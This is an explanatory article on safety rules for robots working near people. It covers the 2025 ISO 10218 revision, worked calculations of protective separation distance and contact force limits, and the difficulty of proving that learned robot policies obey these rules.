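# Safety rules for robots that share space with people, and why it is hard to prove that a learned agent obeys them

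## The robots, the rules and what a proof would have to show

Robot safety is the part of machine safety concerned with keeping robots from injuring people near them. Engineers developed its rules around factory arms that repeat a programmed movement, and wrote many of them as numerical limits, such as the distance a moving robot must keep from a person, the force it may not exceed when it touches one, and the rate at which its stopping system may fail. Companies now also use robots controlled by neural networks, which work out the robot's movements from camera images as it operates. The same limits apply to these robots, but it is hard to show that they obey them, mostly because the proof must cover every situation and every movement a person might make.

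### Three kinds of robot, and the fence

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, defines an industrial robot in *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulator with three or more axes of motion (roughly, joints). The robot may be fixed in place or mounted on a mobile platform, and it works where the public has no access.

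The fixed arm is the oldest kind. Its practical use began with the Unimate, which appeared at a Chicago trade show in 1961 and was then used in a General Motors die-casting plant. It followed stored step-by-step commands and could handle parts weighing up to 500 pounds, according to *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary from the American National Standards Institute. A fixed arm can hurt people only within its reach or within range of whatever it drops or throws, and it stays in place once its brakes close. A wheeled mobile robot's danger zone moves with it, but it too normally stays upright when it stops.

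Cutting the power, the traditional safety measure, creates a new hazard when a robot has to balance, as a two-legged humanoid does. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), the American robotics trade body, explained why in ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). A statically stable robot does not topple when the power goes off, but a dynamically stable one needs continuous control to stay upright.

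Early arms had no means of noticing a person. In the early 1980s a Michigan jury awarded $10 million over a worker whom a malfunctioning robotic system had killed in a car factory, a case that The Legal 500's *Products Liability In Robotics* (2026) cites as an early product-liability suit against the industry. A fence was the obvious safeguard. If the gate has a switch that stops the robot when somebody opens it, the arrangement works whatever the robot inside happens to be doing. Nobody has to predict its path or trust its program. (If every learned robot worked behind a fence, there would be little left to prove about it.)

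Firms want to remove the fences because they take up floor space and keep people out of jobs that need both a person and a robot. Arms slow enough to touch safely don't need a fence, but they get less done. Mantis Robotics (2026), a Californian manufacturer, claims that its MR-1 arm needs no barriers, has the footprint of a human worker, moves at up to 10 metres per second, and slows down when it senses something nearby. The certificate behind these claims is narrower than the word "fenceless" suggests, because it covers the arm and its control system but not the safety of each installation, which someone else has to establish.

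The older rules are less suited to robots that share space with people. In Foley Hoag's *Conversations With The Industry* (2026), Jason Fiorillo, chief legal officer of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, said that traditional frameworks were based on fixed, caged machines, and that relying on a big red stop button has limits once robots move through a building with less supervision.

### How a standard differs from a law

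A standard is a technical document that experts agree on, and it is not legally binding by itself. ISO's national members vote on each draft, and publication needs approval from at least 75% of those voting, according to the foreword of ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010). The European annex to the robot standard ISO 10218-1, reproduced in BSI's British edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), describes the standard as "one voluntary means of conforming" to the safety requirements of the EU's machinery directive. Once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard under that directive, a maker who follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A maker who uses another method has to show compliance without that presumption.

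Franklin told ZDNet Korea that standards are not law but the market makes firms follow them, since a customer or regulator can insist on certification. Autonomy Global's *Connected Robots, Connected Risk* (2026), written by lawyers, adds that courts, insurers and contracting parties also treat such documents as the measure of acceptable practice. However, BSI prints a notice that compliance cannot confer immunity from legal obligations.

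### Risk assessment and the family of documents

Safety standards for machines fall into three types. Type-A standards set out general principles for all machinery. Each type-B standard covers one aspect of safety, such as safety distances, or one kind of safeguard, such as light curtains or pressure-sensitive mats. Type-C standards cover a particular machine or group of machines, and they take precedence over the more general standards where the two differ. ISO 10218 is the type-C standard for industrial robots.

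The type-A standard is *Safety of machinery*, usually called ISO 12100. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the harm's probability and severity. A designer starts a risk assessment by setting the machine's limits, including its purpose, the space it and its users need, and how long it will last. The designer then lists the hazards, estimates the risk from each, and judges whether that risk is low enough.

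Suppose a robot arm loads metal blanks into a lathe and could crush a worker's hand against the chuck. The designer first tries to remove the danger itself, perhaps with a lighter arm or a wider gap. If that isn't enough, the designer adds safeguards, such as a scanner that stops the arm when someone approaches. Finally, the designer provides warnings and instructions for the remaining risks.

ISO 12100 requires the designer to consider a machine's intended use and its "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the designer did not intend but that readily predictable human behaviour can bring about. Lunging to catch a falling part plausibly counts as foreseeable misuse, but setting out to defeat every sensor in the cell may well not. People have to judge which misuse is foreseeable, and their judgement determines which situations the safety case and any later proof must cover.

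### What the 2025 revision asks, and of whom

ISO 10218 has two parts because a robot arm on its own is an unfinished machine, with no gripper or welding torch and no task.

Part 1 sets requirements for the robot maker. They cover mechanical strength, stability, loss of power, operating modes, stopping, and ways of limiting the robot's motion. The maker must also measure stopping times and distances by a prescribed method and supply a handbook. Much of Part 1 concerns safety functions, which are functions of the control system whose failure would raise the risk of injury. One example is the protective stop, which automatically halts the robot when, say, a scanner detects a person.

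Part 2 applies to whoever turns the robot into a working installation, usually a specialist firm called an integrator. ISO defines the "robot application" as the robot with its tool, the workpieces, the task program and the supporting equipment. The integrator assesses the risks of the whole application, lays out the space, chooses the safeguards, sets the parameters of the safety functions and checks the result. A factory that buys an arm and assembles the installation itself has the same duties. Roberta Nelson Shea, who led the ISO working group and works for the manufacturer Universal Robots, stresses this in *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025) because such buyers often assume that Part 2 is for somebody else. She also notes that a finished "robot cell" need not have a fence, since scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions can provide the protection.

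The previous edition dated from 2011, and the revision took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Nelson Shea says the main change is that the new text states requirements that a careful reader could infer from the old one. By her count, the 2011 version of Part 1 required "just a few" safety functions and the new version requires more than 20. A table from the consultancy IBF Solutions lists mandatory functions in Part 2, including an emergency stop, a protective stop and a reduced-speed function that holds the robot to 250 millimetres per second or less.

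The revision also absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification on people and robots working together, into Part 2. The drafters dropped the term "collaborative robot" because collaboration depends on the application: an arm that is harmless with a foam gripper can be dangerous with a knife. The revision also added cybersecurity requirements, since an intruder who can rewrite a speed limit can disable a protection. When the testing company SGS checked a range of Dobot arms against these cybersecurity requirements in February 2026, its checks included access control, secure communication, configuration protection and software updates.

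Part 1 now sorts robots into two classes. A Class I robot has a moving mass of 10 kg or less, a top speed of 250 millimetres per second or less and a maximum force of 50 newtons or less. It must be physically unable to exceed these limits, without relying on a safety function. All other robots are Class II. Makers may build the safety functions of Class I robots to a lower grade of reliability, but Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025) note in *New standards for industrial robots* that an integrator who uses such a robot for a dangerous task may have to raise that grade. They also expect most mobile robots to fall into Class II, because the mass of a moving base counts towards the 10 kg limit.

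These rules apply to workplaces with adult workers. The standard does not cover household, medical or public-facing robots. It also does not cover the hazards of mobility, even though an arm on a mobile platform now counts as an industrial robot. Driverless trucks have their own standard, ISO 3691-4, and a committee is drafting ISO 25785-1 for robots that must balance to stay upright.

The United States adopted both parts as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, which went on sale in September 2025 from $655 (A3, 2025). A third part, for companies that use robot cells, completed the standard on 29 October 2025 (The Robot Report, 2025).

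### Four ways to share a workspace

Robot engineers distinguish four arrangements for letting a person into the robot's space:

- Under monitored standstill, the robot stops and a safety function checks that it stays still while the person is there.
- With hand guiding, the person steers the robot directly through a control device.
- Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot so that the person cannot reach it while it moves.
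- Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it too gentle to injure.

Ferraro and colleagues note that the 2025 text lists only the last three as capabilities for collaboration. Speed and separation monitoring is the clearest example of what a proof would involve, because its rule is a single inequality about distance.

### From a taught path to a learned policy

Traditionally, a technician sets a robot's path by leading the arm through a series of points or typing them in. The controller stores the points, and the robot repeats the same movement, apart from pauses and a few programmed branches. An engineer can watch the whole cycle, find the arm's fastest moment and furthest reach, measure how long it takes to stop in each case, and size the safeguards accordingly.

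A learned policy is a program, usually a neural network, that has learned from recorded examples or by trial and error how to turn sensor readings into robot actions. Some of the largest, called vision-language-action models, take camera images and an instruction such as "put the cups away" and output movements. The program computes the movement step by step as the images arrive rather than following a stored path, so a new shadow or a person in a different coat may change it.

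There are too many possible inputs to check one by one. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits. Nearly all of these images are visual noise that no camera will ever record, but nobody has an exact description of the rest.

This also complicates the integrator's job. Under Part 2, the integrator has to check the application, including the task program. When that program uses a learned policy instead of a taught path, it specifies only a rule for producing movements, not the movements themselves.

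### The statement to prove

A specification is a precise statement of what the robot must never do, in a form that mathematics can check. Formal verification is a proof that a system meets its specification for every input that the mathematical model allows. (Machinery standards use "verification" more loosely, and there it mostly means inspection, measurement and practical tests.)

For speed and separation monitoring, the specification reads: for every situation allowed, for every movement of the person, at every moment, the distance between person and robot is at least what the rule demands. In symbols:

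∀ x ∈ X, ∀ m ∈ M, ∀ t ≥ 0: d(x, m, t) ≥ D(x, m, t)

Here x is a starting situation, including the positions of people and objects, the lighting and the instruction given to the robot. X is the set of starting situations that the risk assessment covers. M is the set of movements a person might make from then on, and t is time. d is the actual distance, and D is the required distance, called the protective separation distance, which depends partly on the robot's speed at time t.

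The inequality applies only while the robot is running and not already stopping. A person can always walk up to a robot, so no rule can make the robot keep the gap open. The rule instead requires the robot to begin a protective stop once the gap has closed to D.

On a taught path, the robot follows one known movement until it halts, whatever the person does within M. With a learned policy, the person's movement changes the camera image, the policy responds, and the robot goes somewhere else. Each pair of x and m can therefore produce its own trajectory, and the proof has to cover them all. The statement concerns the whole robot, so it could hold because the policy itself behaves well or because a separate system halts the robot whenever the policy does not. It applies only to a robot in working order. For components that break, the standards require only that dangerous failures be rare.

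"No accident was seen in testing" is a much weaker claim than the specification, for two reasons. First, testing covers only the situations and movements that happened to occur, out of a practically endless number. No number of uneventful runs can prove that the specification holds in every case, though one breach would refute it. Second, the claim is about injuries, whereas the rule is about distance. If the rule requires 1.2 metres and the robot sweeps past at 0.9 metres from someone who is walking away, nobody gets hurt and the log records no accident. The robot has still broken the rule, and the same sweep might have struck a person walking towards it. Engineers can fix the second weakness by recording distances instead of injuries, but more careful measurement does not fix the first.

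## The minimum distance between a moving robot and a person

The protective separation distance is the smallest gap at which a moving robot can still stop before a person reaches it. It is written D in the specification above, but robot engineers usually write it S. They calculate it by adding up everything that could shrink the gap from when the person sets off a sensor until the robot stops.

The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the old and new texts and finds that the 2025 revision moved the formula into Annex L of ISO 10218-2 and made that annex normative. An integrator who claims to follow the standard must therefore comply with the annex.

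### Adding up the terms

Suppose a person walks straight towards a robot arm that is moving straight towards them. The arm starts to slow down only after the sensor has finished its measurement, the safety controller has processed it and the brakes have engaged. If this reaction time is T and the arm keeps its speed v throughout, it covers a distance of vT before it starts to slow down.

Next the arm brakes. If it slows from speed v to zero at a constant rate a, it stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers (v/2) × (v/a), or v²/(2a). Doubling the speed quadruples this distance. *Safe physical HRI* (2019), which treats distance rules and contact limits together, likewise uses half the arm's top speed to represent braking.

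The person keeps walking while the robot reacts and brakes. At a speed h, the person covers h(T + v/a).

These three terms would be enough if the sensor could detect every part of the body at its exact position. In practice a hand can get some way past a sensor before it responds, so the formula includes an allowance for reaching, C. It also includes two position errors, Z_d for the person and Z_r for the robot. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the general form from ISO/TS 15066:

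S_p(t₀) = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Here t₀ is the present moment, S_h is the person's approach, S_r is the robot's travel while it reacts, and S_s is its travel while it stops. The speeds in the general form may vary, and each of these three distances is a speed added up over time (an integral). If the speeds are constant, the braking is even and C includes the position errors, the formula becomes:

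S = vT + h(T + v/a) + v²/(2a) + C

The person's part of this formula comes from an older standard, ISO 13855, which engineers had long used to decide how far outside a robot's reach to place a light curtain. The robot's movement hardly mattered in that calculation, since the arm couldn't get to the curtain. In a shared space, the person is already within the robot's reach. Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues (2012), in *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring*, describe how the drafters of ISO/TS 15066 added the robot's speed and dimensions to the older equation. The team worked at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement laboratory, and helped to draft this part of the specification.

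### A worked example

*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) uses a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, a deceleration of 2.5 m/s², a walking speed of 1.6 m/s and an allowance of 0.25 m for experiments with a Universal Robots UR10e arm. With these values, an arm moving at 1 m/s covers 0.15 m while it reacts and another 0.20 m in the 1/2.5 = 0.4 seconds it takes to stop. The person walks 0.88 m in those 0.55 seconds. Adding the allowance gives a minimum distance of 1.48 m.

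The same sum for four speeds, with all distances in metres, gives:

| Robot speed | Robot's travel while reacting | Person's approach | Robot's braking distance | Allowance | Required distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 1 m/s | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.48 |
| 2 m/s | 0.30 | 1.52 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 2.87 |

The entry for a stopped robot is the minimum distance a person must be from the arm before it may start moving.

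Whenever the robot moves, the person's approach is the largest term, so braking time matters more than braking distance. At 1 m/s, braking accounts for 0.84 m of the total, because the arm travels 0.20 m and the person walks 0.64 m while it brakes. An arm that braked twice as hard would need only 1.06 m in total. However, harder braking isn't always possible. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, note that with heavy loads, the drive train and the force that the workpiece and its fixture can bear both limit deceleration.

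Optimistic inputs can make the minimum distance look very small. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), a survey of sensors that detect nearby objects, calculates 0.236 m for an arm with a top speed of 5 m/s, before adding the reaching allowance and the error in the person's position. The calculation uses a reaction time of 4 milliseconds, a stopping time of 100 milliseconds and a stopping distance of 50 mm. But an arm that slows evenly from 5 m/s to a stop in 100 milliseconds travels 250 mm, which raises the result to 0.436 m. This is why the standards call for measured stopping times and distances.

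### The highest speed allowed at a given distance

A safety controller usually has to answer the reverse question: with a person this far away, how fast may the arm move? Multiplying the simple formula by 2a and collecting the terms in v gives a quadratic equation:

v² + 2(aT + h)v = 2a(S − C − hT)

Adding (aT + h)² to both sides completes the square, and the solution is:

v_max = √(h² + (aT)² + 2a(S − C)) − aT − h

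*Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) uses the same expression to limit the robot's speed towards the person. With the values from the worked example, the arm may move at up to 0.56 m/s when the person is 1 m away, 1.02 m/s at 1.5 m, 1.41 m/s at 2 m and 2.08 m/s at 3 m, so each extra metre raises the limit by less than the one before.

The relevant speed is that of the most dangerous part of the arm, which may be the elbow rather than the gripper. Szabo and colleagues represented the robot as four circles, for the tool, forearm, elbow and base, and calculated the distance from each circle to each person. Parma and colleagues tracked 18 points on the human body and checked every relevant pair of points.

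This limit suits learned policies because it doesn't depend on why the arm is moving. A separate controller can cap the arm's speed whether the movement comes from a taught path or a neural network. Engineers could retrain the network without recalculating the distance, as long as the reaction time and braking stayed the same.

The simple formula assumes that the robot's speed stays constant during the reaction time. On a taught path, an engineer knows where the arm speeds up and can allow for it, but a learned policy might speed up at any moment. Suppose an arm moving at 1 m/s can accelerate at 2.5 m/s² until the brakes engage. It reaches 1.375 m/s in the 0.15-second reaction time, and the required distance grows from 1.48 m to 1.93 m. Either the calculation has to include that extra distance, or the safety controller has to limit acceleration as well as speed.

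### Where 1.6 metres per second comes from

ISO 13855 covers how far safeguards must stand from a hazard. It grew out of a 1998 European standard, EN 999, and its third edition appeared on 21 November 2024, according to SICK's *From theory to safe implementation* (2025), an interview with the sensor maker's standards manager. The standard uses approach speeds of 1.6 m/s for walking and 2.0 m/s for a moving hand or arm.

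In the 2024 edition, ISO describes these numbers as "time tested and proven in practical experience" and warns that other kinds of approach can be faster or slower. The document covers people aged 14 and over and leaves out running, jumping and falling. Because 1.6 m/s is an agreed figure for walking, not an upper limit on human speed, a proof that uses it does not cover someone who runs.

Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, explains how to choose between the two speeds. The designer may begin with 2.0 m/s. If the result is more than 500 mm, the designer may recalculate with 1.6 m/s, but the distance may not be less than 500 mm. For a machine that takes 0.3 seconds to stop, ignoring other allowances, 2.0 m/s gives 600 mm and 1.6 m/s gives 480 mm, so the safeguard must stand at least 500 mm away.

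The choice also affects the robot formula. When the NIST team used fixed speeds instead of measured ones, it set the person's speed to 2.0 m/s. In the worked example, that value would increase the distance at 1 m/s from 1.48 m to 1.70 m.

The 2024 edition kept the two speeds and changed much of the calculation around them. For a fixed hazard, the formula is now:

S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

K is the approach speed. T here means the whole response time, from the sensor's first response until the machine is safe, so it includes braking. A designer who measures T has to use the longest of ten measurements. D_DS is the reaching allowance, formerly called C. When someone approaches a detection field at right angles, the designer now has to consider whether they could reach over, through or under it, according to the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation. Z adds distance to allow for factors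 such as measurement error and weakening brakes.

The new edition also makes a change that matters more for robots: it includes a "dynamic" distance for moving hazards, which adds a term for the hazard's own travel. In Pilz's version, this term is the hazard's starting speed multiplied by the response time, minus the distance by which braking shortens its travel, plus an amount for any acceleration before the control system reacts. If there is no such acceleration and the hazard brakes evenly to a standstill, the term equals vT + v²/(2a) in the notation of the worked example, the same two robot terms as before. The general standard on safeguards therefore now contains much the same reasoning as the robot standard.

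### What the sensors can detect

The robot standards don't prescribe how a robot should detect a person. Joe Falco, a NIST engineer, told Tech Briefs that the choice is mainly up to the integrator, who might use a vision system, laser scanners at ankle level or just a light curtain.

A light curtain is a row of light beams between two posts, and interrupting a beam stops the robot. The curtain detects that someone has crossed the beams but not where they went afterwards, so if a person can get completely inside the protected space, ISO 13855 calls for further measures to prevent the robot from restarting while they are inside.

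A laser scanner sweeps a beam through a horizontal plane and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. The NIST team mounted two scanners about 0.4 m above the floor, facing each other across roughly 5 m of workspace. Software grouped the readings into legs and the legs into people, then estimated each person's position and speed. A scanner at this height can't detect an outstretched arm, so the reaching allowance has to account for the arm. Raising the allowance from 0.25 m to 0.8 m, roughly an arm's reach, would increase the minimum distance at 1 m/s from 1.48 m to 2.03 m.

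The testbed also revealed two ways a person might go undetected. One person could block the scanner's view of another. The software could calculate which areas were hidden, but the team had not yet passed this information to the controller that stopped the robot. The tracker also detected people by comparing each scan with a recording of the empty room, and it ignored places where the recording showed furniture. If somebody moved a table and nobody made a new recording, a person could walk undetected through the space where the table had been.

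Depth cameras can locate the head, arms and hands, which reduces the need for a large reaching allowance. Parma and colleagues report that manufacturers have begun to sell certified systems that track people in real time, following a 2022 technical specification for vision-based protective devices, and that radar has also advanced quickly. Their setup combined a stereo camera with a sensor that used radar and a camera to check the person's position.

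Certification matters because the safety function depends on the sensor. An ordinary depth camera may supply more detail than a laser scanner, but nobody has shown that it fails rarely enough to be relied on to trigger a protective stop.

### Fixed zones and recalculated distances

*A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes the usual arrangement in industry, which divides the workspace into three areas. The robot runs at full speed while a person is in the green area, slows down when they enter the yellow area, and stops when they enter the red area. The system typically doesn't measure how fast the person is moving.

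The formula determines the size of the areas. Suppose the robot from the worked example runs at 2 m/s in the green area and 0.25 m/s in the yellow one. The red area must begin at least 0.70 m from the robot, the required distance at 0.25 m/s. The yellow area must begin far enough away for the robot to finish slowing down before the person reaches the red one. Slowing down takes 0.85 seconds, including the reaction time. In that time the robot can travel 1.09 m and the person 1.36 m. Added to the 0.70 m, this means the yellow area must begin about 3.15 m from the robot.

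Fixed zones are easy to inspect, but they are often larger than the situation requires. If a person stands 1.5 m from this robot, the zones limit it to 0.25 m/s. A controller that applies the formula continuously could allow 1.02 m/s, even if it assumes that the person might walk towards the robot at any moment.

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes a more exact approach. A computer calculates every position that the robot and the person could reach while the robot brakes, and stops the robot before the two sets of positions can meet. With continuous measurements of the person's pose, the robot can keep working with someone about 0.2 m away. The distance in the worked example was 0.49 m, so reducing it to 0.2 m would need a quicker reaction, a smaller allowance, or both.

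A controller might also replace the assumed walking speed with the person's measured speed. If the person 1.5 m away is standing still, the formula would then let the robot move at 2.15 m/s. But the robot would need about a second to stop from that speed, and the person could start walking in the meantime. A calculation that uses the measured speed therefore can't cover every movement the person might make unless it also includes how quickly people can speed up.

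The NIST testbed could use either fixed maximum speeds or measured speeds. It followed a draft of the specification that ignored the direction of movement, so even when a person was walking away, a stopped robot didn't restart until the gap was large enough again. To test the system safely, the team used a mannequin on a rolling platform instead of a person, and tracked the mannequin and the robot with independent measuring equipment. The robot passed if it stopped completely before the gap fell below a minimum that allowed for the size and position error of both the robot and the mannequin.

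In 2012, commercial robot controllers had no interface that let the distance calculation stop and restart the robot, so the NIST team had to write its own software to do this. *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016) still describes the function as one that external observer systems provide.

### What the rule costs

A robot that keeps its distance from people spends time waiting, and Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (2025) say in *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* that fixed zones lengthen its work cycle when people approach often. They add that the standard's distances are lower bounds, which integrators have to increase to suit the sensors and the risk assessment. In their own system, a neural network learns how much each available task is likely to slow the robot, and the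 robot picks the task with the least expected delay, without any change to the safety system.

In an extreme example, Parma and colleagues simulated a robot arm picking and placing objects for 15,000 seconds near a person whose movements they had recorded. With the speed limit from the formula above, the arm ran at 15% of its planned speed on average and completed 41 laps. With their preferred controller, it completed 789. That controller used a control barrier function, which limits the robot's commands so that it stays within a safe region. It also used the person's measured acceleration and could move the arm off its planned path, but the arm reached only about 93% of its target points. In a physical test, the arm sometimes moved towards the person when the predicted gap was already below the threshold. The plain rule can slow a robot severely around a busy person, but part of the gain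 over it comes from relaxing what the robot has to do and what it assumes about people.

Bajrami and colleagues, at the Fraunhofer Institute for Manufacturing Engineering and Automation (Fraunhofer IPA), studied the drawbacks of keeping this distance in two working robot cells at two companies. Each cell had a laser scanner that monitored a protective field, where the robot had to stop, and a warning field around it, where the robot's speed rose steadily with the person's distance. The researchers added a depth camera that recorded where people stood and walked over several shifts. Software distinguished people working at the cell from people passing by.

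Under the formula, a larger protective field allows the robot to move faster, but people walk into it more often and stop the robot. A smaller field causes fewer stops but requires a lower speed or harder braking. The researchers replayed the recorded movements against several possible fields, counted the stops each would have caused, and chose the field with the smallest expected loss of time. Every field they considered had to satisfy the distance formula, so the robot still had to protect someone who stood where people rarely did.

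In one cell, the method reduced the protective distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. With the worked example's values instead of the cell's own, the shorter distance would lower the highest permitted speed from 1.21 m/s to 0.96 m/s. A slower robot can still get more done if it stops less often. Over the test period, productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells.

That figure is only a rough indication. The researchers give one average, without separate results for the two cells or a comparison with a similar cell that kept its old field, so other changes in the factories could have contributed. Non-disclosure agreements prevented them from publishing all the data, and they describe the results as indicative rather than statistically representative. They also cite larger savings from methods that resize the zones while the robot moves. Scalera and colleagues (2022) reported that task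 time fell by up to 60.8% compared with fixed zones, but under idealised sensing conditions.

In the Fraunhofer study, a safety engineer reviewed the camera's proposal before anyone changed the protective field, and the camera never controlled the robot. The companies allowed the trial only because a camera error could worsen the proposal but couldn't make the installed safeguards fail.

Even so, the researchers found no test customers beyond these two firms. Companies worried about data protection, and the two participants were reluctant to alter a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance test, because any change required a new risk assessment.

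A survey of German system integrators points to the same difficulty. Bauernhansl, Huber and Kraus (2025) conducted it for a research centre run by two Fraunhofer institutes, and Bajrami and colleagues report its results. Three quarters of the respondents said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve, and they named ISO/TS 15066 most often. Of the problems they reported in putting robots into service, 43.8% concerned the risk assessment, which they found slow and largely subjective. These are the opinions of people whose work the standards constrain, and Bajrami and colleagues don't say how many took part. (Kraus is also an author of both studies.)

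In the same survey, 66% of respondents said that safety data would help them with a risk assessment, but only 32% thought it worthwhile to use such data to reassess a cell already in operation. Bajrami and colleagues conclude that their method would be most useful at the planning stage, before a company has an approved safety concept that it would need to reassess.

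## Limits on force when contact is allowed

For power and force limiting, ISO 10218-2 now sets a maximum force, pressure and energy for each region of the body that a moving robot might touch. These limits first appeared in ISO/TS 15066 and are meant to keep contact below the point where it starts to hurt. ISO/TS 15066 does not allow even slight injuries.

### Bumps, clamps and the first half second

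If a robot hits a hand in open space, the hand swings away and absorbs only part of the robot's energy. Engineers call this an unconstrained contact. In a constrained contact, such as when the hand is lying on a table, the hand can't move away, so it absorbs all of the energy, and the robot may then keep pressing on it.

The force limits also depend on how long the contact lasts, and they change after half a second. The force of a collision peaks almost immediately, and a sustained press may follow. For a hand, the limit is 280 newtons (N) during the first half second and 140 N after that, which is roughly the weight of 14 kg. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) applied both limits to collisions with bare and padded robots.

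The specification ISO/TS 15066 confused two distinctions, whether the body part can recoil and how long the contact lasts, according to *ISO/TS 15066*, a critique from the Technical University of Munich by Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022). If a robot pins a hand against a table and springs back after 0.2 seconds, the 140 N limit applies under one definition because the hand couldn't recoil. Under a guide from the testing company TÜV Austria, the same contact would count as a brief impact because it was short, and the limit would be 280 N. The final draft of the 2025 edition defines clamping and free contact separately, according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*.

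### Where the limits come from

The German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV, 2019) explains that pressure limits apply to slightly sharp parts of a robot and force limits to blunt ones. The two kinds of limit also have different origins.

The pressure limits come from tests on volunteers. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes how researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a small, angular plunger against about 100 people, at 29 places on the body, to measure the pressure at which pain begins.

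The evidence for the force limits was weaker. According to a later report for DGUV, the limits in ISO/TS 15066 rest on a literature survey, and nobody had verified them on human subjects. The Fraunhofer Institute for Factory Operation and Automation has since tested more than 100 people with a pendulum and an algometer, a device that presses on the body with a measured force. It used the results to calculate new limits for all 29 places.

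Researchers in South Korea have run similar tests. Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, pressed on 29 body parts of 40 healthy men. Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, tested 90 men at 15 sites, including the forehead. Neither study included women, so they leave open whether the limits protect women equally well. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* concludes that experiments seem to confirm ISO's limits for clamping by blunt objects, but that results vary widely between studies. Some of that variation may come from the size of the object. Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, tested volunteers with contact pieces of several sizes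 to develop a crash dummy that can detect when contact would be painful.

The final draft limits the energy of blunt contact to 0.49 joules (J) for the hand, 1.3 J for the lower arm, 1.5 J for the upper arm, 1.6 J for the chest and 0.11 J for the face. A 100-gram apple gains about 1 J when it falls one metre.

For most of the body, ISO/TS 15066 allows a brief impact to reach twice the force allowed for a sustained press, but not for the skull, forehead or face. The limit for the skull and forehead is 130 N. A separate ISO draft on contact with machinery in general gives limits only for the body up to the shoulders.

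### From a force limit to a speed limit

A robot's controller can set the robot's speed much more easily than the force of a collision, so engineers need to convert force limits into speed limits. The standard models the body part as a mass m_H behind a spring of stiffness k, and the robot as a mass m_R. The two approach each other at speed v.

When they collide, some of the energy pushes the body part along and the rest compresses the spring. The energy available for compression is ½μv², where μ combines the two masses:

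μ = 1 / (1/m_R + 1/m_H)

A spring compressed with force F stores an energy of F²/(2k). Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed that keeps the force within its limit:

v_max = F_max / √(μk)

The standard estimates the robot's mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus its load. An arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load therefore counts as 12 kg. For a hand, the standard's values are m_H = 0.6 kg and k = 75 N/mm, or 75,000 N/m. This gives μ = 0.57 kg. With a limit of 280 N, the highest speed is 280 / √(0.57 × 75,000), or about 1.35 m/s. At that speed the hand's tissue compresses by 3.7 mm and absorbs 0.52 J, close to the 0.49 J in ISO's list.

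A clamped hand can't move away, so engineers can treat its mass as infinite, and μ becomes the robot's full 12 kg. For the forehead, the standard's values are 4.4 kg and 150 N/mm, as *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists them. The same arm would then have these speed limits:

| Contact | Force limit | μ | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
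| Hand, free to move | 280 N | 0.57 kg | 1.35 m/s |
| Hand, clamped, limit for a brief impact | 280 N | 12 kg | 0.30 m/s |
| Hand, clamped, limit for a sustained press | 140 N | 12 kg | 0.15 m/s |
| Forehead, free to move | 130 N | 3.2 kg | 0.19 m/s |

The three hand speeds come from different readings of ISO/TS 15066 for a hand that a robot pins briefly and then releases. The fastest is nine times the slowest. The specification has no formula for clamping, so the two lower speeds extend its model for free contact to that case. When it is unclear which part of the body a robot might hit, the robot has to use the limit for the most vulnerable part.

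Many collaborative robots back away when they detect a collision, which shortens the time they press on the person but does little to reduce the first peak in force. In the clamped example, the force peaks after about 20 milliseconds, while the collision response in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* took up to 100 milliseconds, which is typical of current methods. The robot's speed and mass at the moment of contact determine the peak.

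According to the same paper, the draft standard treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe, but heavy robots exceed the force limits at that speed. The paper cites impact measurements that Kirschner's group published in 2021. The formula supports the objection, since it gives a force above 280 N on a clamped hand when a robot moving at 0.25 m/s has an effective mass above 16.7 kg. Under the standard's rule, an arm with 30 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load exceeds that effective mass.

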